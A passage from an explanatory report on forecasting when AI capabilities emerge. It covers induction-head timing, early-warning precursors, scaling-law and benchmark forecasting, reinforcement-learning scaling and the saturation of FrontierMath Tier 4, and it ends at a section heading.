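The timing turns out to be quite predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends on the batch size B, which is the number of passages the model processes per update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each passage:

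tokens before induction heads form ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads will form after about 46 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and about 410 million with a batch size of 512. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986. Before starting a run, a developer can therefore work out roughly when induction heads will form. But the formula came from watching them form in many earlier models, and it covers only this one mechanism.

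### What an early sign requires

Nanda and colleagues had to finish training the network and analyze it before they knew which five frequencies to track, so their progress measures could not have warned anyone about that first run. The researchers also say that the measures are specific to one task, took a lot of manual work, and can't predict when the test score will change. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive a measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

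Once researchers have identified a mechanism, however, they can use it to predict the change in later runs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this by using the previous-token head as a warning of induction. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters. The models learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order of the warnings almost perfectly matched the order in which the models learned induction. The best rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it mostly detected a change already under way.

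Howe also trained models that could never learn induction, to count false alarms. The warning gave no false alarms in the first language. In a second language, designed so that a previous-token head was useful even without induction, it went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. A rule that also required some early copying ability had no false alarms in either language. A good early sign of a dangerous ability therefore has to distinguish a part that is developing into that ability from the same part doing something else, which takes fairly detailed knowledge of the mechanism.

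A warning system can also stop working when the training method changes. In Howe's experiments on grokking, the best forecaster gave a median of 10,400 steps of notice on ordinary runs. The notice fell to zero on runs where the size of the network's parameters was artificially controlled.

Researchers would much prefer a measure that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests 63 combinations of measure, time window and threshold on one type of network. Only one detected grokking early in every run without false alarms, and with so many combinations tried, its success could easily be luck. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes a detector that worked on new runs, but only five networks in its test grokked. Howe's general-purpose measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false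 alarms in a follow-up test.

There is less evidence from real language models. Howe checked public checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo families and found that the previous-token head came first in all seven series. One OLMo-2 checkpoint, at 1 billion tokens, had the head but no copying ability, and the next one tested, at 21 billion, had both. This shows that the order holds outside toy models, but it doesn't test a forecast, because each series contains only one run per configuration. Howe limits the claims to small models and abilities with a known precursor. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, hopes that developers will eventually monitor training for the precursors of unsafe behavior and intervene before it forms, which would require knowing the precursors of abilities far more complicated than copying.

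Even a reliable precursor might not give much time. Across 80 of Howe's runs, the warning typically came 84% of the way from the start of training to the appearance of the ability. If the same ratio held in a 100-day training run, the warning would come about ten days before an ability that appeared on day 60, but only a few hours before induction heads, which form in the first day or two.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

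Pretraining loss can stay smooth while single skills appear suddenly, because it is an average. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, go further and explain why it follows a power law. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If skill number k is useful on a share p_k of tokens, then for some positive constant a:

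p_k ∝ k^−(a+1)

Suppose that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where that skill matters. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove comes from all the others. Adding up their frequencies gives approximately:

remaining loss ∝ (n+1)^−(a+1) + (n+2)^−(a+1) + … ≈ n^−a / a

This is a smooth power law in n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the remaining loss also falls as a power of model size. Michaud and colleagues measured a at about 0.083 in the Pythia models. With that value, doubling the number of skills removes less than 6% of the remaining loss. When a model that already has 1,000 skills learns one more, its remaining loss falls by less than 0.01%.

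This also suggests why induction heads leave a bump in the loss curve while other abilities do not. Repetition is common in almost any text, so models learn to handle it early, and this skill affects many of their predictions.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that meets their assumptions. It contained 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to predict whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly.

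Real language fits the quantization model less neatly. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on many skills at once. They concede that gradual underlying learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of skill frequencies from first principles but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. The quantization model shows how a power law could arise from many sudden gains, but it is still unclear whether most of what a language model knows comes in separate pieces.

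In principle, the quantization model could also forecast abilities. If the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is useful, a developer who knew how often a dangerous skill would help predict the training text could estimate when a language model would learn it. But there is no obvious way to measure this frequency for a skill like planning a cyberattack. The quantization model also usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), so a language model would probably learn the skill before the predicted date.

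### When identical training gives different results

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments on random seeds Berti and colleagues summarised, shows that an average can hide two very different groups of models. As a made-up example, suppose 40% of runs at one model size score 90% on a task and the rest score zero. The average is 36%, a score no model got. If 60% of runs succeed at the next size, the average rises to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%.

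They found this pattern in small transformers trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on sums of 40 digits. To check whether exact-match scoring was responsible, they replaced it with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes continuously. The runs still fell into two groups.

Their experiment with larger models is less informative than it first appears. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised the last layers of each, and retrained them on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10% they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above, and beyond 20% they all scored around 25% or better. But guessing gives 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format.

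The experiment shows that a split between copies of a model can be invisible in their pretraining loss. The split also appeared in their loss on the MMLU questions, but the distribution of their training losses had a single smooth peak.

Chance also affects when a model learns something. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple test of repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, and the others learned at widely different times. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart.

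To find the cause of a jump, the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after it into the checkpoint before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one did, so it had lacked little besides the right attention patterns. In a separate artificial task, fixing attention on the right places from the start made learning smooth and almost immediate.

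These results seem to conflict with those of Aoyama and colleagues, who found that model size had no effect on when induction heads form, probably because the two groups measured different events. Aoyama and colleagues dated the first rise in an attention score, whereas Baherwani and colleagues dated the point when the right answer to a particular prompt became the model's top prediction. Induction heads can start to form at a predictable point in training, but the time until the model uses them successfully can still be unpredictable.

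Random variation between runs could also provide some warning. In the addition experiment, no run succeeded below a certain model size. Just above that size, a few runs did very well, though most kept failing until the models were considerably larger. A developer who trained many small models and looked for rare successes, instead of averaging their scores, could learn that an ability was within reach before a typical model had it. Zhao and colleagues needed 200 runs at each size to see this clearly. That many runs is practical for toy models but not for large ones, so they randomised only the last layers of Qwen.

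## Forecasting GPT-4's scores before it was trained, and later attempts

Developers can't train their largest models hundreds of times, so they have to forecast from much smaller ones. The best-known attempt is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss and how well it would do on a set of programming problems.

### What OpenAI predicted

OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. Its researchers trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted a curve to their losses:

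L(C) = aC^b + c

C is computing power, and a, b and c are constants. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows, and the loss approaches c, which more computing power can't reduce. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. It describes the prediction as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

The programming problems came from HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and fitted another power law, this time to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power:

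−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^−k

This is essentially the relation that forecasts GPT-3's three-digit addition well. As a made-up example, suppose the left-hand side is 3 for a model with a thousandth of the full-sized model's computing power, and k is 0.2. For the full-sized model, the left-hand side should then be 3 ÷ 1000^0.2, or about 0.75, so the typical pass rate rises from 5% to 47%.

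OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

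The method is seriously limited as a source of warning because it could forecast how reliably GPT-4 would do things small models occasionally managed, but not whether it would do things they never did. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The average logarithm also doesn't determine the ordinary score, which is the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two with 30% each, but their average pass rate is 50% rather than 30%. OpenAI reports no forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

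OpenAI also describes a task on which extending the trend from earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The task, hindsight neglect, comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. A model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy fell with size among OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

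OpenAI's warning time was probably about the length of GPT-4's training run, even though its forecast spanned a 1,000-fold increase in computing power. The small models must use the same methods as the large one, so a developer can train them only after settling on those methods. Outsiders had no warning, because OpenAI published the predictions together with the results. It also withheld GPT-4's size and computing power, so nobody else could repeat the forecast. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

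### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

Many researchers now forecast benchmark scores in two steps, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out. They first use computing power to predict the model's loss on the benchmark's own questions, and then convert the loss L into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score ≈ a × σ(b × (L − l₀)) + c

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, l₀ is the loss at the midpoint of that rise, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Most of the problems arise in the second step.

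Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why this happens with multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer had also led the "mirage" paper a year earlier. They tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the stages of scoring. Scoring starts with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. The next step discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model gets the point if the right option has the highest probability.

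Each stage weakens the correlation with computing power. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the initial probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling reduced that share to 40%, and converting the results to right or wrong reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

The damage comes from the wrong options. Here is an invented question with four options, answered by three models of increasing size:

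| Model | Probability of right option | Probabilities of wrong options | Loss on right option | Right option's share after rescaling | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.9 | 40% | 0.48 | Right |
| Medium | 0.06 | 0.09, 0.02, 0.01 | 2.8 | 33% | 0.71 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.6 | 50% | 0.34 | Right |

The loss on the right option improves steadily, but the answer goes from right to wrong and back. The medium model has learned that one of the wrong options is plausible but hasn't yet learned to reject it. The Brier score, where lower is better, also gets worse before it improves, so using a continuous metric doesn't solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score didn't restore the lost correlation in real models either.

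To predict accuracy from probabilities, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. In the models they tested, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the right one. They argue that this variation does not cancel out over a benchmark, because each point depends on which option is most probable, not on the average.

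This last step is less convincing than the rest. Their correlations are for single questions, and the average score over a thousand questions can rise fairly smoothly even if the answers to many of them switch back and forth between right and wrong. A question that every model except the smallest gets right also has a low correlation with computing power, though it is very easy to forecast. They have found a real source of error, but the correlations don't show how large the error in a benchmark forecast would be.

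### How many tasks scale predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, as the models improved, scores fell, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden climb.

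Even a clean trend may not hold when the experimental set-up changes. Two research groups had tested models on ten of the same tasks, and Lourie and colleagues show three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores followed a smooth curve while the other's went up and down. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Changing only the text used to measure the loss could also change which of two training datasets seemed to produce the better model.

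The 39% probably understates how many tasks can be forecast, because it counts only those that fit one simple shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three of the earlier paper's authors, trained a neural network to extend accuracy curves without assuming any shape. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. But it relies partly on the scores so far, which contain little information while a model still scores no better than chance.

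*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well such models predict each token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when given the text before them. Forecasts based on these measurements extended across an 18-fold increase in computing power, with about half the error of other methods. The measurements also ranked 18 reasoning models on unseen tasks with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

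### Predicting when a flat curve will rise

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tackled the hardest case, in which every available model still scores at chance. They finetuned small models, training them further on examples of the task. These models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and more finetuning examples raised that threshold further. This suggested predicting the threshold for prompted models by finetuning on smaller and smaller amounts of data and extrapolating to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

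Like Du and colleagues, they put pretraining loss on the horizontal axis. They described accuracy as flat until the loss L falls to a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and k, α and C are constants they fitted to the finetuned models. To get the forecast, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

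They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict the threshold up to a 4.3-fold increase in computing power ahead on MMLU, 3.9-fold on school mathematics problems, 2.3-fold on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9-fold on CommonsenseQA.

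An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size, because loss falls slowly as models grow. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models and APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The loss at 325 billion is only about 0.15 lower than at 70 billion, so an error of 0.1 would mean misjudging the required size by a factor of nearly three. They could not check the prediction, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

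If a developer's largest runs used four times as much computing power each year, a reach of 4.3 times would give about a year of warning, and a reach of 1.9 times would give less than six months. Snell and colleagues say their method's reach falls far short of OpenAI's 1,000 times. The comparison is a bit unfair to their method, since OpenAI was forecasting problems that its small models could already solve occasionally. A year's warning of a dangerous ability would be valuable, but that estimate is based on the developer keeping the same training data. Someone also has to write examples of the dangerous task, and finetuning on them may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents carry out.

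### Models trained heavily by reinforcement learning

In 2023, a forecast of a pretrained model's performance also applied, approximately, to the finished product. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such a forecast does not apply as closely to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

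*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining. Estimates based on older models held up for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but the best attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising, probably because training after pretraining improved.

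Researchers have therefore looked for similar curves in reinforcement learning itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, 16,000 GPU-hours were enough to predict the results up to 45,000.

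The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and each curve applies to only one way of training. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, so a forecast made before that fix would have been too low even if the curve fitted well.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried forecasting scores on other kinds of task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fitted curves to its scores over the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much computing power. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less so for coding and planning. It was also unclear from the early results which curve to use, because an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic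 axis fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict how quickly a larger model, with 72 billion, would improve at mathematics, and their prediction was close. Training on mathematics brought little improvement in other subjects, so their formula is of little use for predicting performance in those subjects.

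In these tests, forecasts extended to only two to three times the computing power or model size they were based on, and they worked best on problems like those in training. That range gives very little warning. With a thousand GPUs, the second half of Khatri and colleagues' longest run would take about two days. A forecast made halfway through a three-month run at a steady pace would give six weeks of warning.

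Longer forecasts may be possible. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions across a hundredfold increase in computing power, though for game-playing agents rather than language models. The choice of metric mattered here too, as a version of the Elo rating used in chess was much more predictable than the average game score.

Pretraining loss might also give earlier warning of how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and puzzle performance rose in magnitude from 0.93 with little reinforcement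 learning to 0.99 with a lot. They found a similar pattern at 14 stages in the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model. A developer could therefore estimate the effect of reinforcement learning before running it, at least for models this small and with a fixed training method. However, they warn that short runs cannot show the limit of a model's performance.

Another early sign is what a pretrained model can do when given many attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly turns rare successes into reliable ones. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which supports this view, models that solved more problems in repeated attempts generally also did better after reinforcement learning.

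The sign isn't fully reliable, though. On the reasoning task BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues found that a pretrained model solved 34% of the problems when allowed 1,024 attempts at each, and 51% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Ordinary scores can be even less reliable. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compares five ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. The model with the lowest accuracy before reinforcement learning, 27.5% compared with 45.9% to 48.8% for the others, had the highest accuracy afterward, at 61.1%.

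There is little public evidence about how well the largest developers can forecast. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave the new model "smooth, predictable gains", including on tasks outside the training data. It presents curves from the finished run but no forecast made beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how early Meta could have predicted the gains.

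## FrontierMath and the saturation of benchmarks

Any benchmark scored from 0% to 100% can make steady progress look uneven. Scores stay near 0% while models are much too weak for the benchmark, then rise, and level off near 100% once models are much too strong for it. FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is a good example. The best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

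### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics benchmarks could barely distinguish between the leading models. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which had not been published before. Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate problems to problems for beginning doctoral students, and the best models at first solved fewer than 2% of them. After reasoning models began to make progress, Epoch AI added 50 harder problems as Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these, typically by spending a few weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question that a computer can mark.

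On FrontierMath, a model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large whole number or an exact formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists a limit of one million tokens per problem. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. Guessing almost never works, so a model that can't solve any of the problems scores close to 0%.

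Nobody grades the reasoning, however, and models sometimes find an easier solution than the problem's author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a preliminary analysis suggesting that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the work.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI originally kept private. Its models did worse on those 28 than on the other 20, though they should have done better if access had inflated their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%.

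### From 5% to 97.6%

These were the record scores on Tier 4 at seven points:

| Date | Model | Developer | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI | Original | About 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Original | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Original | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Original | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Original | 38% |
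| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Corrected | 97.6% |

AI World puts o4-mini's score at 6.3%, which would be three of the 48 problems, and reports that most leading models scored zero. The final score is equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. GPT-6 Astra also solved the only problem that no model had previously solved. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

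Experts had expected AI to take much longer to solve the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would take several years to solve even the Tier 3 problems, and Igor Pak, another mathematician, thought some problems might take 50 years. Epoch AI had written on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

The largest rise in the table, 50 points between March and June 2026, came partly from changes to the test. An audit had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the corrected version, with similar rankings. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 60% on the original test. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% by solving 18 of 48 problems.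 If about 30 of the 48 were sound and it got no credit on the others, it solved about 60% of the sound ones, and the rise to 88% was closer to 30 points than 50.

Epoch AI had also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. This probably mattered less than the errors. In an earlier trial on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5 scored 25% with the old limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens.

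### How steady progress becomes a steep climb

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The steepness, a, depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a is large, and a small gain in ability takes a model from solving few of them to solving most.

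Solving the equation for ability gives:

C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ a

At a score of 10% the right-hand side is −2.2/a, and at 90% it is +2.2/a. A model must therefore gain 4.4/a units of ability to go from 10% to 90%. If the best models gain r units a year, this takes 4.4/(a × r) years. Outside that period, we learn little from the test about how good the models are.

Ho and colleagues estimate r at 0.55. For a test with an invented steepness of 8, the climb takes 4.4 ÷ (8 × 0.55), or one year:

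| Months before or after the score reaches 50% | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | −0.55 | 1.2% |
| −9 | −0.41 | 3.6% |
| −6 | −0.28 | 10% |
| −3 | −0.14 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| +3 | 0.14 | 75% |
| +6 | 0.28 | 90% |
| +9 | 0.41 | 96.4% |
| +12 | 0.55 | 98.8% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but the score rises by 2.4 points in the first three months and by 25 in the three months before the midpoint. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect about 11% at the midpoint. The actual score of 50% would look like a jump of roughly four years' progress at the forecast rate, although the models improved at a constant rate throughout.

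Tier 4 fits this account fairly well. An S-curve through its first and last scores climbs from 10% to 90% in about nine months. It reaches about 50% in January 2026 and 70% in March, when the highest published scores were 31% and 38%. Counting only the sound problems, as above, raises those scores to about 50% and 60%. The same adjustment to the launch score would lift the curve by five to ten points, so the March result still looks low. But with only about 30 sound problems, the margin of error is wide. Steady progress is enough to explain most of the scores, though a curve fitted to so few points can't rule out a real change of pace.

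This would have been difficult to predict. A forecaster in October 2025 had two useful scores, three problems solved in July and six in October. An S-curve through them reaches 50% around June 2026. On the flat part of the curve, a single problem can move the forecast by about three months in either direction. If GPT-5 Pro had solved one problem fewer, the same method would have given September, and with one more, the end of March.

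The number of problems that any model has ever solved can give an earlier sign, because rare successes often become reliable ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) applied this measure to Tiers 1 to 3, where the best single run had solved 29% of the problems and all runs together had solved 57%. Epoch AI had projected that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026, and thought the 57% made this plausible. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June, although on the corrected problems.

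On Tier 4, this sign came only a month or two ahead. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that at least one model had solved nine of the problems, or 19%, when the record for a single model was 13%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% the next month. In January the share solved by at least one model was 35%, and the single-model record passed that in March. The count also helps show how much of a model's score comes from problems that no other model had solved. Of the 15 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January, other models had already solved 11, so most of its score came from greater reliability on problems already solved.

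### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Each test is informative only briefly, so Ho and colleagues combined many tests into a single scale. As a simplified example, suppose two tests both have a steepness of 1. Model A scores 73% on the easier test, which puts it one unit above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the harder one, which puts it one unit below. The harder test is therefore two units more difficult. If model B scores 73% on the harder test, it is two units more able than model A, even if it never took the easier one.

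They did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so they excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which would have been poorly connected to the rest. They then used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduced all the scores.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's units or zero point. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every steepness leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65.

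The best models' abilities rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), though the pace seems to have picked up in 2024. The fitting used no information about release dates, so this steady trend is decent evidence that the method finds something real. Repeating the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks mostly gave slopes between 0.43 and 0.64. The scale also correlates closely with time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

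Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses different units, in which GPT-5 scores about 150. The index reached 166 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Where the index is weak

A single number hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But on a version of the index built from software-engineering benchmarks, Lee found that Fable led by 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that Claude models did better at coding than their overall ability implied, and worse at a test that involves images. The ECI therefore gives limited information about any particular danger, because a large gain in one skill may barely change the index, just as it may barely change pretraining loss.

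The index is also least reliable for the strongest models and the hardest tests, which matter most for warning. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new test, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard, so Ho and colleagues thought their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. In late 2025 they rated the hardest ones well beyond the ability of any existing model, and Tier 4 was saturated within a year.

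Near the ceiling, small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. On a test of 41 problems, with the steepness and rate of progress used above, going from 20 correct answers to 21 represents about eight days of progress, while going from 39 to 40 represents two months. A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so estimating ability then requires other tests and a term in the fit that penalizes extreme values.

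The spacing of the scale depends on the assumed relationship between ability and benchmark score. Under the S-curve, improving from 80% to 90% takes twice as large a gain in ability as improving from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the two gains equal, and it fitted the data about as well. The choice makes little difference to the long-run trend, but it could change whether one new model looks like a jump. The scale's zero point is also arbitrary, so it is meaningless to call a model with an ECI of 165 "10% better" than one with 150.

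People choose benchmarks with current models in mind. Epoch AI's collection favours tests that models have not yet saturated, and FrontierMath's Tier 4 exists because models were getting better at Tiers 1 to 3. The index may therefore look steady partly because people keep adding suitably harder tests. In principle the method can separate progress in the models from changes in the tests, since it estimates the difficulty and steepness of every test. But this works only if scores on all the tests follow the same S-shape, which is doubtful for tests as different as a multiple-choice exam and a set of programming tasks. The collection also leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

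Deliberate tuning to the tests seems to be a smaller problem. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers publicly report with ones they don't. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress. The difference could be due to chance.

### What saturation does to warning

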